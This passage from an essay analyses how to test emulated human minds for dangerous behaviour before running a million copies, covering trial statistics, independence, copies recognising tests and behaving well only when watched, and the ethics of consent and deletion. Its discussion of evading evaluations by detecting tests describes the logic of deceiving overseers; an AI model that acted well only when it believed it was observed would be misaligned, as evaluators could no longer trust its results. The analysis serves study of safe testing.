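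The table shows how likely a template is to pass every trial, for different true failure rates:

| True failure rate | 300 trials | 3,000 trials | 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% | 5% |

A 0.1% limit on the failure rate would be excellent for one employee, but a million copies that each met such a situation once a day could still have up to 1,000 serious failures a day. The project would need three million clean trials to bring the limit down to one in a million. It should also be careful about testing many templates and keeping whoever passes, because if it tested twenty whose true failure rate was 0.1%, on average one would get through 3,000 trials without a failure by luck.

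The trials also have to be independent. If the emulation's software is deterministic, a copy that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs will do the same thing every time, so running one scene 3,000 times would amount to one trial. Testers would have to vary the scenes. Even then, 3,000 scenes about stealing money would reveal little about how a copy treats a prisoner.

For the same reason, the limit applies only to situations like those in the tests. The 0.1% figure does not cover kinds of events that the testers never thought of, such as the copy learning that it has gained control of its own servers. It also does not cover a copy that has run for longer than the test copies did, so a sensible rule would be never to run a working copy for longer than copies of the same state ran in tests.

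The most serious weakness is that the copy might recognize the test. The template would have known about the testing program before the scan, so every copy would expect to be tested. If a copy recognized 90% of the tests and behaved well in those, only 300 of the 3,000 trials would count, and the limit for situations it took to be real would be 1%. If it recognized all of them, the trials would not show how it behaves in real work.

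If half of the dangerous people who passed the earlier screening would recognize every test, a clean result would at best roughly halve the remaining risk, however many trials the project ran. The people most likely to recognize a test are also those who have already fooled psychologists, relatives and housemates.

The project could try to keep copies unsure whether they are being tested, because a dangerous copy that thinks it is probably in a test has good reason to behave. But if the project ran 3,000 tests and then put a million copies to work, a copy that knew these numbers would assume that its job was real. To prevent this, the project would have to keep staging tests for as long as it used the template, in numbers comparable to the real jobs, and make the tests hard to tell from the jobs. A copy that behaved well only because it might be in a test would still be dangerous, but it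 might do no harm until it found proof that nobody was testing it.

### The people being tested

A faithful emulation may be a person who can suffer. If so, a staged test is an experiment on a human being, and many of the useful tests would involve humiliation, fear, loneliness or the belief that one has hurt somebody. If each trial lasted one subjective hour, 3,000 trials would amount to 125 days of experience, and three million to about 342 years. As with the simulated settlement discussed earlier, simulated victims convincing enough to fool the emulation might really be hurt.

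It is also unclear whether ending a test kills the copy. Some people would say it does, while others would compare it to losing the memory of an afternoon, because the saved state still exists. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned toward thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. He adds that the question did not cover copies that exist side by side, as they would here. Short tests are easier to defend on either view, because the copy loses less when they end.

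A project would naturally ask the template to agree to all this before the scan. He could consent to the scan itself, the use of his brain and records, and tests on him while he was alive. He could also say whether he wanted anyone to run a copy of him, and what should happen to the saved state if it failed. He could agree in general terms to being deceived, as people do in some psychology experiments.

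But he could not consent for somebody else, and a running copy has its own experiences and interests. Hanson suggests that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. This has some merit, since a new copy would remember signing the agreement and would start out with the template's reasons for signing. Still, the template stood to gain a kind of immortality, while the copy in the test has a bad hour and is then deleted. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, gives people in medical research the right to withdraw at any time. If a copy is a person, it should keep that right regardless of what the template signed before the scan.

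It would be better to ask the copy itself for consent. The project could start one copy in comfortable conditions, explain the tests and give it plenty of time to decide. If it agreed, the project could save its state and start every test from there, so that each test copy would remember agreeing after the scan. Each one should also be able to stop its test at any moment. This consent would still be imperfect, because the copy depends on the project for its existence and may be afraid to refuse. Remembering the agreement would also make the tests easier for the copies to recognize, and a test that a copy stopped early would not count as a clean trial.

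If a template failed the test, the project would be left with a saved state of a dangerous person who had done nothing wrong outside that test. Deleting the saved state might be killing him, and running it in comfortable confinement would mean guarding him indefinitely. Storing it without running it seems the least bad choice, provided the template had agreed beforehand and the project could keep anyone else from running it.
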